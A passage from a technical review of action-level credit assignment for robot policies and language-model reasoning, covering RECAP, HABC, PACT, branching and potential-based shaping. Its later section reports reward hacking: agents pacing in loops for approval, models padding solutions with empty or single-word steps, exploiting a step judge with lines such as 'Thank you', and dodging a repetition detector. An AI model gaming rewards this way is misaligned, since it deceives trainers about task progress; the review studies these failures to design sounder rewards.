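The lookahead $N$ determines how many steps before a failure get a low advantage. In the failed cup attempt, the predicted reward falls when the cup drops at step 40. With $N$ = 1, only that step has a low advantage. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which applies RECAP's labelling to a humanoid robot for shops, uses $N$ = 25. This would lower the advantage of steps 16 to 40, including 24 sound reaching commands. *DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) sums the rewards to the end of the attempt, which would lower the advantage of all the first 40 steps. A longer lookahead makes the labels more like one label for the whole trajectory. A shorter one locates the fault more precisely, but only if the value function's prediction falls as soon as the bad grasp happens.

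The threshold need not be zero, so a positive label doesn't always mean a positive advantage. During pre-training, Amin and colleagues set it at the 30th percentile of the predicted values for each task. In later versions, O'Mahoney and Havoutis label 30% of actions positive, and *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* labels 40% positive. Amin and colleagues describe their threshold and treatment of interventions as practical choices that may not be optimal.

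#### Results on real tasks

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on two-armed robots that folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. Each task took 5 to 15 minutes. Compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The success rate exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. In a separate test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar centred and facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

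These gains come from new data and new labels together. To test how the policy uses the labels, Amin and colleagues trained policies on the same robot data with two other methods. One weighted each action by its advantage, and the other was a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both resulting policies completed fewer shirts and shorts per hour than the one trained with RECAP. None of the comparisons included a method that labelled every action with its attempt's outcome, so they don't show whether estimating advantages was better than using the outcomes directly.

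O'Mahoney and Havoutis compared RECAP-style labels with fine-tuning on successful attempts only. Average success in simulation was 77.2% with the labels, 74.8% with successes only and 75.1% for the starting policy. On two physical tasks, removing a pen lid and unplugging a cable, the labels raised average success from 44% to 60%, a gain of 2.3 standard errors over 100 attempts per policy. In simulation, success rose from 41.5% to 61.9% with new camera views but fell from 77.8% to 64.0% with new object layouts. Fine-tuning on successes also discards the failures, so the comparison changes the data as well as the labels.

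### No more evidence than the outcomes contain

The 1,000 attempts in the opening example would give 50,000 derived labels but only 1,000 binary judgements. Let $Q$ be the true quality of the actions, $Y$ the $n$ outcomes, $D$ the recordings and $L$ the labels that a fixed procedure computes from $D$ and $Y$. Information theory then guarantees that

$$I(Q;L\,|\,D)\;\le\; I(Q;Y\,|\,D)\;\le\; n \text{ bits}$$

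where $I$ is the information that two quantities share. The labels can't contain more evidence about the actions than the outcomes do. Anything else they seem to reveal comes from the model's assumptions, such as which moments it treats as similar.

A value function can still make the evidence easier to use by pooling many attempts. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two grasps, which succeed 60% and 40% of the time. If the engineer labels each grasp with the outcome of its attempt and conditions the trained policy on success, the policy chooses the better grasp 60% of the time. If the engineer instead uses a value function that correctly labels the better grasp positive and the other negative, the policy conditioned on the positive label always chooses the better grasp. Both sets of labels come from the same outcomes, but the value function's labels directly identify the better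 grasp.

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, tested whether this helps in practice. Their simulated arm had to move a chess king between named squares. They trained policies on 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 of an earlier policy's own attempts, and changed only how they labelled those attempts. Each policy then made 1,000 test moves:

| Training | Success |
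|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 29.9% |
| Outcome copied onto every action | 29.8% |
| Labels from a value function | 30.0% |
| Labels from value functions that had not seen the attempt | 31.3% |
| Demonstrations and successful attempts, without labels | 32.9% |

This is a clean comparison of copied and derived labels, and it found no clear difference. The standard error of a difference between two rows is about 2 points, so the test could have missed a small benefit. The policy did use its label, since with copied outcomes its success rate was 30% when the input was "positive" and 24% when it was "negative". But none of the methods clearly improved on the demonstrations, so the extra attempts may have contained little for the policy to learn, however they were labelled. Kripner and Straka also left out RECAP's advantage-based pre-training, trained each policy once and studied only one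 task.

The value function was a source of error. A version with 3 billion parameters memorised its training episodes and did no better than chance on new ones. With perfect memorisation, $V(o_t)$ equals the reward that followed, so the formula gives every action an advantage of zero. A smaller network, trained for one pass over the data, avoided memorisation. It still labelled 48% of the moments in failed attempts and 72% of those in successful attempts positive. Some of the actions labelled positive in failed attempts may have been sound, as in the cup attempt, but the experiment had no independent labels to check them against.

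Even a well-trained value function can miss the cause of a failure. O'Mahoney and Havoutis point out that RECAP's reward mostly ranks situations by how near the task seems to completion, so a secure grasp and a barely adequate one can get almost the same value. They replaced the penalty for each step with one for images that look unlike the original training data. Reported success at unplugging the cable rose from 72% to 87%, but the pen-lid task, where a correctly formed grasp slips, showed no clear gain. The new reward relies on familiar-looking scenes being good, so it would penalise an unusual but successful recovery.

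### When a human rescues the attempt

Outcomes are harder to use when a person intervenes. Suppose an operator takes over at step 46 of the cup attempt, picks up the cup and returns control at step 61. The robot then puts the cup on a shelf. The attempt succeeded, so copying the outcome to each action would label the bad grasp desirable.

HABC, a method from *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by applying the outcome only to the current policy's actions after the last intervention. In the example, the robot's actions from step 61 onwards count as part of a success, and its first 45 steps get no outcome label. The operator's actions serve as demonstrations. If no one intervenes, the outcome applies to the whole attempt.

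This rule prevents a mistake from being labelled good because of a later rescue, but it doesn't label the mistake bad. It also leaves unlabelled 39 reaching commands that were sound, and it doesn't use the takeover as evidence that something had gone wrong.

HABC trains two predictors on these outcomes. One estimates the probability $p$ that the attempt will succeed, and the other estimates $V_e$, minus the number of steps left until success. Each action in a successful attempt gets a weight

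$$g=1+\tanh\big((1-p)\,A_v+p\,A_e\big)$$

where $A_v$ is the change in the log-odds of success and $A_e$ measures whether the action made faster progress than expected. If an action raises the chance of success from 50% to 80% and progress is as expected, its weight is 1.6. If success is already 90% likely and the action makes no progress, its weight is 0.28. The policy imitates actions in proportion to their weights, and actions from failed attempts get a weight of zero. HABC thus produces a graded weight instead of a binary label.

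Fang and colleagues tested HABC on three two-armed tasks: zipping a marker into a pencil pouch, putting a bottle in a paper bag and filling a snack bag. They measured each success rate over 50 trials.

| Task | Demonstrations only | HABC, first stage | Best later HABC policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil pouch | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Paper bag | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Snack bag | 12% | 22% | 38% |

The first stage is the fairer comparison because HABC had the same training budget as the rival methods that learned from new data. HABC beat all of those methods. The best later policies had further rounds of data, and Fang and colleagues also began weighting the operator's actions. The rival methods didn't get this extra training, and choosing the best of several policies tends to overstate performance.

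No experiment isolates the effect of HABC's rule about who was in control. A baseline based on RECAP lacked the rule, but it also used a single predictor and discarded roughly three-quarters of the policy's actions. Removing HABC's efficiency predictor made successful attempts longer on all three tasks, but that version kept the rule. A direct test would run HABC without the rule, copying the outcome onto every action before and after the intervention.

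#### Lowering the value of the mistake

PACT goes further and lowers the estimated value of the robot's actions before an intervention. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) builds PACT on HIL-SERL, a reinforcement learning method that lets a human take over from the robot. HIL-SERL trains a network called a critic to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the future reward after action $a$ in situation $s$. The reward for success also raises the estimates for earlier actions in the attempt, so when a human rescues the robot, the critic can assign a high value to the mistake that preceded the rescue.

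PACT first trains a model on 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. It then looks for a fall in estimated progress before the takeover. This replaces a fixed window of actions with one that depends on what the robot did. At the takeover, in situation $s_h$, the method compares the critic's scores for the policy's action $a_\pi$ and the human's action $a_h$. If the critic prefers the policy's action, PACT subtracts

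$$\omega_t\,\big(Q(s_h,a_\pi)-Q(s_h,a_h)\big)$$

from the critic's target for each action in the poor stretch. The weight $\omega_t$ rises from 0.05 at the start of the stretch to 1 at the end. A separate loss moves the policy towards the human's action and away from its own.

In the cup example, PACT would flag roughly steps 37 to 45, because it checks up to four steps ahead for a decrease in progress. The bad grasp at step 40 would get only about 15% of the full correction, while a harmless lift at step 45 would get all of it. The lower values can then spread back to the grasp as the critic trains, but the correction doesn't precisely identify the cause. Liu and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce systematic overestimation, not as an exact value for each step.

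Across five physical tasks, PACT raised average success from HIL-SERL's 58.0% to 82.5% and reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%. On one task, inserting a block into a board, success after 30 minutes of training was 90% with the full method, 80% without the policy's extra loss and 60% without the critic's correction. This comparison is better evidence for correcting credit than HABC provides for its rule, though it comes from a single task.

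RECAP labels every human correction positive, which assumes that the human's action is better than the robot's. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested this assumption with eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. People tended to intervene when progress stalled, but a reference measure of action quality rated their action above the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. RECAP's rule could therefore reinforce many actions that were no better than the robot's. A sequence of corrections might still rescue the attempt even if some of the corrective actions were poor.

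### Restarting from a shared point

Branching estimates an action's value by having a language model write part of a solution and then several separate continuations of it. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes using this share directly as a graded label or converting it into a binary one.

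With $n$ continuations and a true success rate of $q$, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

With five continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/5} \approx 0.22$, or 22 percentage points. Estimating an action's effect takes two such measurements, one before it and one after, and the standard error of their difference is about 32 points. If an action lowers the success rate from 60% to 40%, there is a 37% chance that the measured rate won't fall when five continuations are run from each point. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations.

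Branching five times at each of fifty steps takes 250 continuations. Each continuation covers half the attempt on average, so together they need about as much computation as 125 full attempts.

A common way to make the label binary is to mark a step as good if any continuation succeeds. With $N$ continuations, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the probability of a positive label as

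$$1-(1-q)^N$$

If a step reduces the chance of success from 90% to 30%, at least one of five continuations will still succeed 83% of the time, giving the step a positive label. Positive labels based on only one or two successes are therefore the least reliable.

Sampling more continuations wouldn't remove every error, because the estimate depends on the model that completes the solution. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) notes that a wrong step can get a good label because the model corrects itself later, and a right step can get a bad label because the model fails afterwards. *SCAN* (2025) also attributes much of the gap in quality between these labels and human ones to the limits of the completing model. Automatic and human labels also disagree partly because they define a good step differently. If the model reliably corrects a wrong step, the step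 barely lowers its chance of success, but a mathematician would still mark it as an error.

#### Branching with a fixed budget

*Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses branching in reinforcement learning for language models that can search the web and run code. The method, CBPO, makes 16 attempts at each problem. Six start from the beginning, and up to ten branch from points where the model was uncertain about its next words. If there are fewer than ten branches, the remaining attempts also start from the beginning.

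Each continuation gets credit according to its own outcome, while the shared text before the branch gets the group's average credit. CBPO measures the standard deviation of the group's outcomes, which is 0.5 if two of four continuations succeed and zero if all four do. It strengthens credit where outcomes vary more than usual and weakens it where they vary less. This adjustment never changes the sign of the credit, so it can't turn a reward for a lucky step into a penalty.

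The spread in outcomes also doesn't reliably show which decision mattered. The continuations share everything before the branch but can differ in every decision after it, so a mistake much later could produce the same spread as a bad choice at the branch.

With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, CBPO averaged 66.0% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.3% for ARPO, the best competing method. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the averages were 69.3% and 67.1%. All the reinforcement learning methods had the same limit of 16 attempts. Removing the adjustment for varied outcomes lowered CBPO's average by 3.0 points for the smaller model and 2.9 for the larger.

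That drop is surprisingly large, given that the adjustment can change credit by at most 10% under Wang and colleagues' settings. About nine-tenths of the drop comes from two benchmarks with 30 problems each. Without the adjustment, each model solved four fewer problems across the two benchmarks combined. The effect was in the same direction for both models, but it needs a larger test.

#### Software and physical robots

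Branching requires restarting from exactly the same state, which text and simulators usually allow. Some software doesn't allow it, because an agent that has sent an email or changed a live database can't undo that by returning to an earlier point in the text.

On a physical robot, a restart would have to restore even details that the cameras didn't record. Kripner and Straka needed a person to reset the chess king before each physical trial, and Amin and colleagues list human resets as a limitation of RECAP. Labelling one fifty-step attempt with five branches per step would need 250 resets, most of them to awkward mid-movement positions. At one minute each, the resets would take more than four hours.

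Robot methods therefore usually use other attempts to estimate what would have happened, while language-model methods can generate new continuations and check the outcomes. The bound on information still applies to this branching, but each continuation adds an outcome. Interventions also add evidence, since the operator chooses when to take over and what to do.

| Method | Main cost | Main source of error | Resets needed |
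|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | One outcome per attempt and a value function; operator corrections are optional | The value function misjudges progress, or the lookahead spreads blame too widely | To the start of each attempt |
| HABC | An operator, outcomes and two predictors | Sound actions before a takeover get no outcome label, and the record of who was in control may be wrong | To the start of each attempt |
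| PACT | An operator, demonstrations, a progress model and a critic | The model mistakes a necessary backward movement for a fault, or the human's action is no better | To the start of each attempt |
| Branching | Several continuations from every chosen point | Few continuations, and dependence on the model that completes them | To the exact point of each branch |

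## Can action-level labels teach shortcuts of their own?

Before preference optimisation, researchers had people train agents by approving or disapproving of single actions. Some agents learned to collect approval without finishing the task.

### Two ways to use approval

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a system in which a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. The system learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the person's response to action $a$ in situation $s$, and the agent picks the action with the highest prediction, without adding up the approval it could receive later. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the response is a direct label on recent behaviour.

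Standard reinforcement learning would instead treat each response $h_t$ as a reward and maximise the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t h_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

Whether a bad step scores 0 or −1 matters even in a very simple task. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor five steps from its goal, and a judge scores each step towards the goal 1 and each step away 0. Walking straight to the goal earns 5 and ends the attempt. Pacing forwards and backwards earns 1 every two steps, so it earns more than the direct walk if it continues for more than ten steps. If steps away score −1 instead, pacing earns nothing because each step back cancels a step forward.

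Under the 1-and-0 scores, only heavy discounting would make finishing worth more than stepping back and forth. For a robot one step from the goal, finishing earns 1, while stepping back and forth forever earns $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. That is more than 1 whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.62, and engineers who write rewards by hand rarely set it below 0.9.

### Loops that people approve

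In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether people create such loops. They asked 39 people to train cartoon dogs to reach a house by following a path and staying out of the garden. After each isolated move, the person chose a response on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to treats (+1).

A dog could walk up the path, cut back through the garden and return to its starting point in six moves. Each person's responses to these moves summed to +1.20 on average, and the sum was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Seventeen people mostly rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 17 approved of any move that stayed on the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could have earned approval at every step by pacing back and forth. Only one person's responses suited a learner that maximises total reward.

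In a second experiment, 37 people each trained a single dog over eight simulated days. They still gave the loop an average of +0.67, although they praised correct moves less as the dog improved. The dogs followed a script in both experiments, so the results show what people reward but don't show how a learner would respond.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, took recorded feedback from 19 people who had taught a simulated car to climb a hill, and modelled each person's responses. An agent trained to maximise the undiscounted sum of predicted approval got the worst possible task score with all 19 models. It also collected more predicted approval per attempt than an agent that considered only the next response. In a live experiment with a small maze, 86.6% of trainers gave feedback that added up to a positive total around at least one loop. Knox and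 Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had earlier named this the "positive circuits" problem.

Part of the problem is that the agent stops earning approval once it reaches the goal. In another version of the maze, the agent returned to the start after each success and could keep earning. Under that rule, the corridor robot would earn 1 point per step by walking to the goal repeatedly, compared with half a point per step for pacing. With this change, agents in the 2014 study generally did well at every discount factor below 1.

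### What changes when nothing is summed

Action-level KTO uses labels much as TAMER does. How the loss changes an action's probability depends on that action's label and log-ratio and on the shared reference point $z_0$, but not on the labels of later actions. The loss therefore gives a policy no incentive to move to states where approval is common, or to pace back and forth.

KTO could still produce pacing if the labels were wrong. Training on labels from the people who approved of every move along the path would make steps both towards and away from the house more likely.

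KTO also cannot correct a label that is right locally but wrong for the task as a whole. *IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) points out that an agent may have to move away from its goal to reach a door. Suppose the way round a wall begins with three steps away from the goal, and a judge who labels by distance marks them undesirable. KTO makes those steps less likely, even if the route ends in success. A learner that summed a penalty of 1 for each of those steps and a reward of 10 for success would take the detour. Summing the labels lets a later success outweigh a bad label, but it also lets the learner gain reward by going in loops.

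Repeated rounds of KTO might bring back a milder form of the shortcut problem. If a policy takes a pointless step and the judge marks it desirable, training makes that step more likely in the next round, even though no trajectory-level score rewards it. This follows from the form of the loss, but none of the experiments in this section measured it.

### Language models that pad for a step judge

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They rewarded correct answers and added a score from a step judge, a second model that rates each step of reasoning. The trained model learned to write long strings of short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji.

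The model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems before training and 30.6% after training on correct answers alone. With the judge's scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the training data and later fell further. A correct answer earned 5 points and each step earned up to 1, so six well-rated but useless steps could earn more than a correct answer, and one solution received over 146 points.

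Gao and colleagues propose two changes to the scores. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so good steps get no reward and bad ones get a penalty. Delta gives each step its score minus the next step's. When training adds up the rewards from any step onwards, the later scores cancel. This leaves only that step's score and the reward for the final answer, so extra steps can't increase the total.

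Using both changes raised accuracy to 31.4%. That is less than one standard error above training on correct answers alone, but the combination did better on nearly every measure across six models. The main benefit was that the judge's scores no longer ruined training.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame the summing of step scores. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on summed scores, training collapsed at update 25. Summing strongly favoured preliminary thoughts about a problem over attempts to solve it, because the judge rated the thoughts highly and found errors in the attempts.

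Their remedy replaces the sum with a minimum. If $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and step $w$ has the lowest score of the $n$ steps, the return for step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7, their sum is 1.9. Adding a trivial step that scores 0.9 raises the sum to 2.8 but leaves the minimum at −0.5. Using the minimum makes credit coarser, however, because the two sound steps before the mistake also get −0.5. Li, Wang and colleagues object in *Step-GRPO* that the minimum can also give too much weight to a detour in otherwise coherent reasoning.

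Using the minimum step score delayed exploitation of the judge but didn't end it. At about update 270, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that their judge reads from left to right, so its rating of such a line can't take into account that no solution follows. Using the minimum probably contributes too, because each additional step could lower the overall score.

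Before that point, the model trained on step scores alone averaged 48.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, the same as with training on correct answers alone. (Cheng and colleagues report this average as 49.3%, but their five results average 48.3%.) With step scores, the model needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. These figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect the later collapse.

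Padding was still a problem in *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which rewarded every correct step before the first error in a failed solution. The models began dividing their work into smaller steps. A step with two sound calculations followed by a mistake counts as wrong, but splitting it into three steps earns credit for the first two.

Liu and colleagues reduced this inflation by not rewarding the last part of the correct stretch. The resulting method beat training on outcomes alone by 1.4 to 1.9 points, averaged over eight benchmarks, for each of three models. They describe this change as a mitigation and call for a more principled fix. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still lists Clip and Delta as ways to stop models gaming step rewards through repetition. The models in these three sets of experiments had at most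 8 billion parameters, and a stronger judge might be harder to exploit.

### When local rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a condition in 1999 under which extra rewards for single moves don't change which policy is best. Give every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

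$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over an attempt of $T$ moves, the potentials in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, every completed attempt from the same start gets the same total extra reward, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies does not change. This method is called potential-based shaping.

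In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal and let $\gamma$ = 1. A step forwards then earns +1 and a step back −1, the same scoring under which pacing earned nothing. The 1-and-0 scores equal half of these amounts plus a bonus of 0.5 for every step, and pacing earns reward under them because of that bonus.

Human labels don't necessarily meet the condition. With $\gamma$ = 1, the scores around any loop must add up to zero, but the dog's loop added up to +1.20. Binary labels make the condition harder to meet because they can't vary in size. Suppose the cup robot gets +1 for each of 39 reaching commands and −1 for the bad grasp that drops the cup. If the cup lands where it started and the judge approves of the arm's return for another try, each cycle earns at least +38. The bad grasp would have to score −39 or lower to cancel that gain.

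Advantages meet the condition if training uses their numerical values. On average, an action's advantage equals its immediate reward plus the shaping term $\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, whose potential is the value function. Reducing each advantage to its sign discards the magnitudes that make the shaping terms cancel.

Breaking the condition doesn't always do harm. Wu and colleagues studied penalties that generally lack the potential-based form. They prove that such a penalty lowers the task reward of the best policy by at most

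$$\frac{w\,C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest penalty for one action and $w$ is its weight. This is a loose guarantee, since $\gamma$ = 0.99 makes the bound a hundred times the largest weighted penalty. In a simulated task where an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, a lightly weighted penalty for distance from a target accompanied a rise in average success from 90.5% to 98%. Each average covered only three training runs.

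### Labels that encode a method

Ignoring future approval avoids loops, but Knox and Stone observe in the 2014 study that a model of immediate approval can encode only a policy, not the goal behind it, so the trainer has to micromanage the agent.

A trainer might know an eight-step route through a building and label every departure from it undesirable. If a six-step route exists, action-level training lowers the probability of its first step, so the policy becomes less likely to complete it. A reward of −1 for every step until the goal would favour the shorter route even if nobody knew about it. That reward would also still apply if someone blocked the familiar route, whereas training on the labels would keep steering the agent towards the obstruction.

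Labelling actions by their advantage would in principle avoid penalising a better method, such as the simulated robot's pushing. But the judge would have to recognise that an unfamiliar move is good before seeing its result, which is harder than recognising a good move that is familiar.

### Mistakes that repeat

A majority vote removes many labelling errors if they are independent. It does much less when many judges share a misconception.

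For example, suppose that in the dog experiment all 17 people who approved of staying on the path would approve of a step along it away from the house, and the other 22 would not. A majority of five people chosen at random from such a population would still approve of that step about 38% of the time, and asking one of the 17 five times would give the same result as asking once.

Automatic judges can also be consistently biased. Gao and colleagues trained their step judge on labels from branching, where a step counted as correct if any of eight continuations succeeded. A pointless step doesn't change the chance of success, so if the model has a reasonable chance of solving the problem, the step is usually labelled correct even though its advantage is close to zero. This may be one reason the judge rated padding so highly.

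A policy trained on biased action-level labels can learn the bias. More labels from the same source would reinforce it, because the error recurs wherever the same kind of action appears.

### Outcomes, new judges and missing labels

The most direct remedy is to tie step labels to final outcomes, as Step-KTO does by adding an outcome loss. Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers for a tenth of their training problems and combined them with the minimum of the step scores. Average accuracy rose to 53.3%, and training stayed stable. Nearly all of the 5-point lead over either signal alone came from one benchmark of 40 problems, on which the combined method solved 33 instead of 24. The gain in stability is therefore better supported than the gain in accuracy.

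An outcome signal helps only if step rewards can't outweigh it. Training with summed step scores collapsed at update 25 even with the same share of correct answers. Liu and colleagues also tested averaging the step scores and mixing the result with the outcome, which did worse than outcomes alone for all three models. Their own method uses the step judge only on failed solutions, so a correct solution always gets full credit.

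Another remedy is to retrain the judge on the policy's latest behaviour. Cheng and colleagues consider this essential but leave it for future work, while Li and colleagues warn about the cost of collecting new step labels. A single update to the feedback may also not be enough. In a run with doubled step rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in correct answers, and training collapsed within five updates. When Cheng and colleagues then gave no credit to solutions that a repetition detector flagged, the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

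A judge can also leave uncertain actions unlabelled. TAMER makes no update when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may not be paying attention. Liu and colleagues ignore the judge's exact scores and use the judge only to find the first error, which is easier to check than whether a step deserves a score of 0.7 or 0.9.

KTO handles missing labels easily because each action has its own term in the loss, which an engineer can leave out. Omitting labels could also protect new solutions. If a judge leaves an unfamiliar action unlabelled, training doesn't directly lower its probability, and an outcome label can still credit the action if the attempt succeeds.
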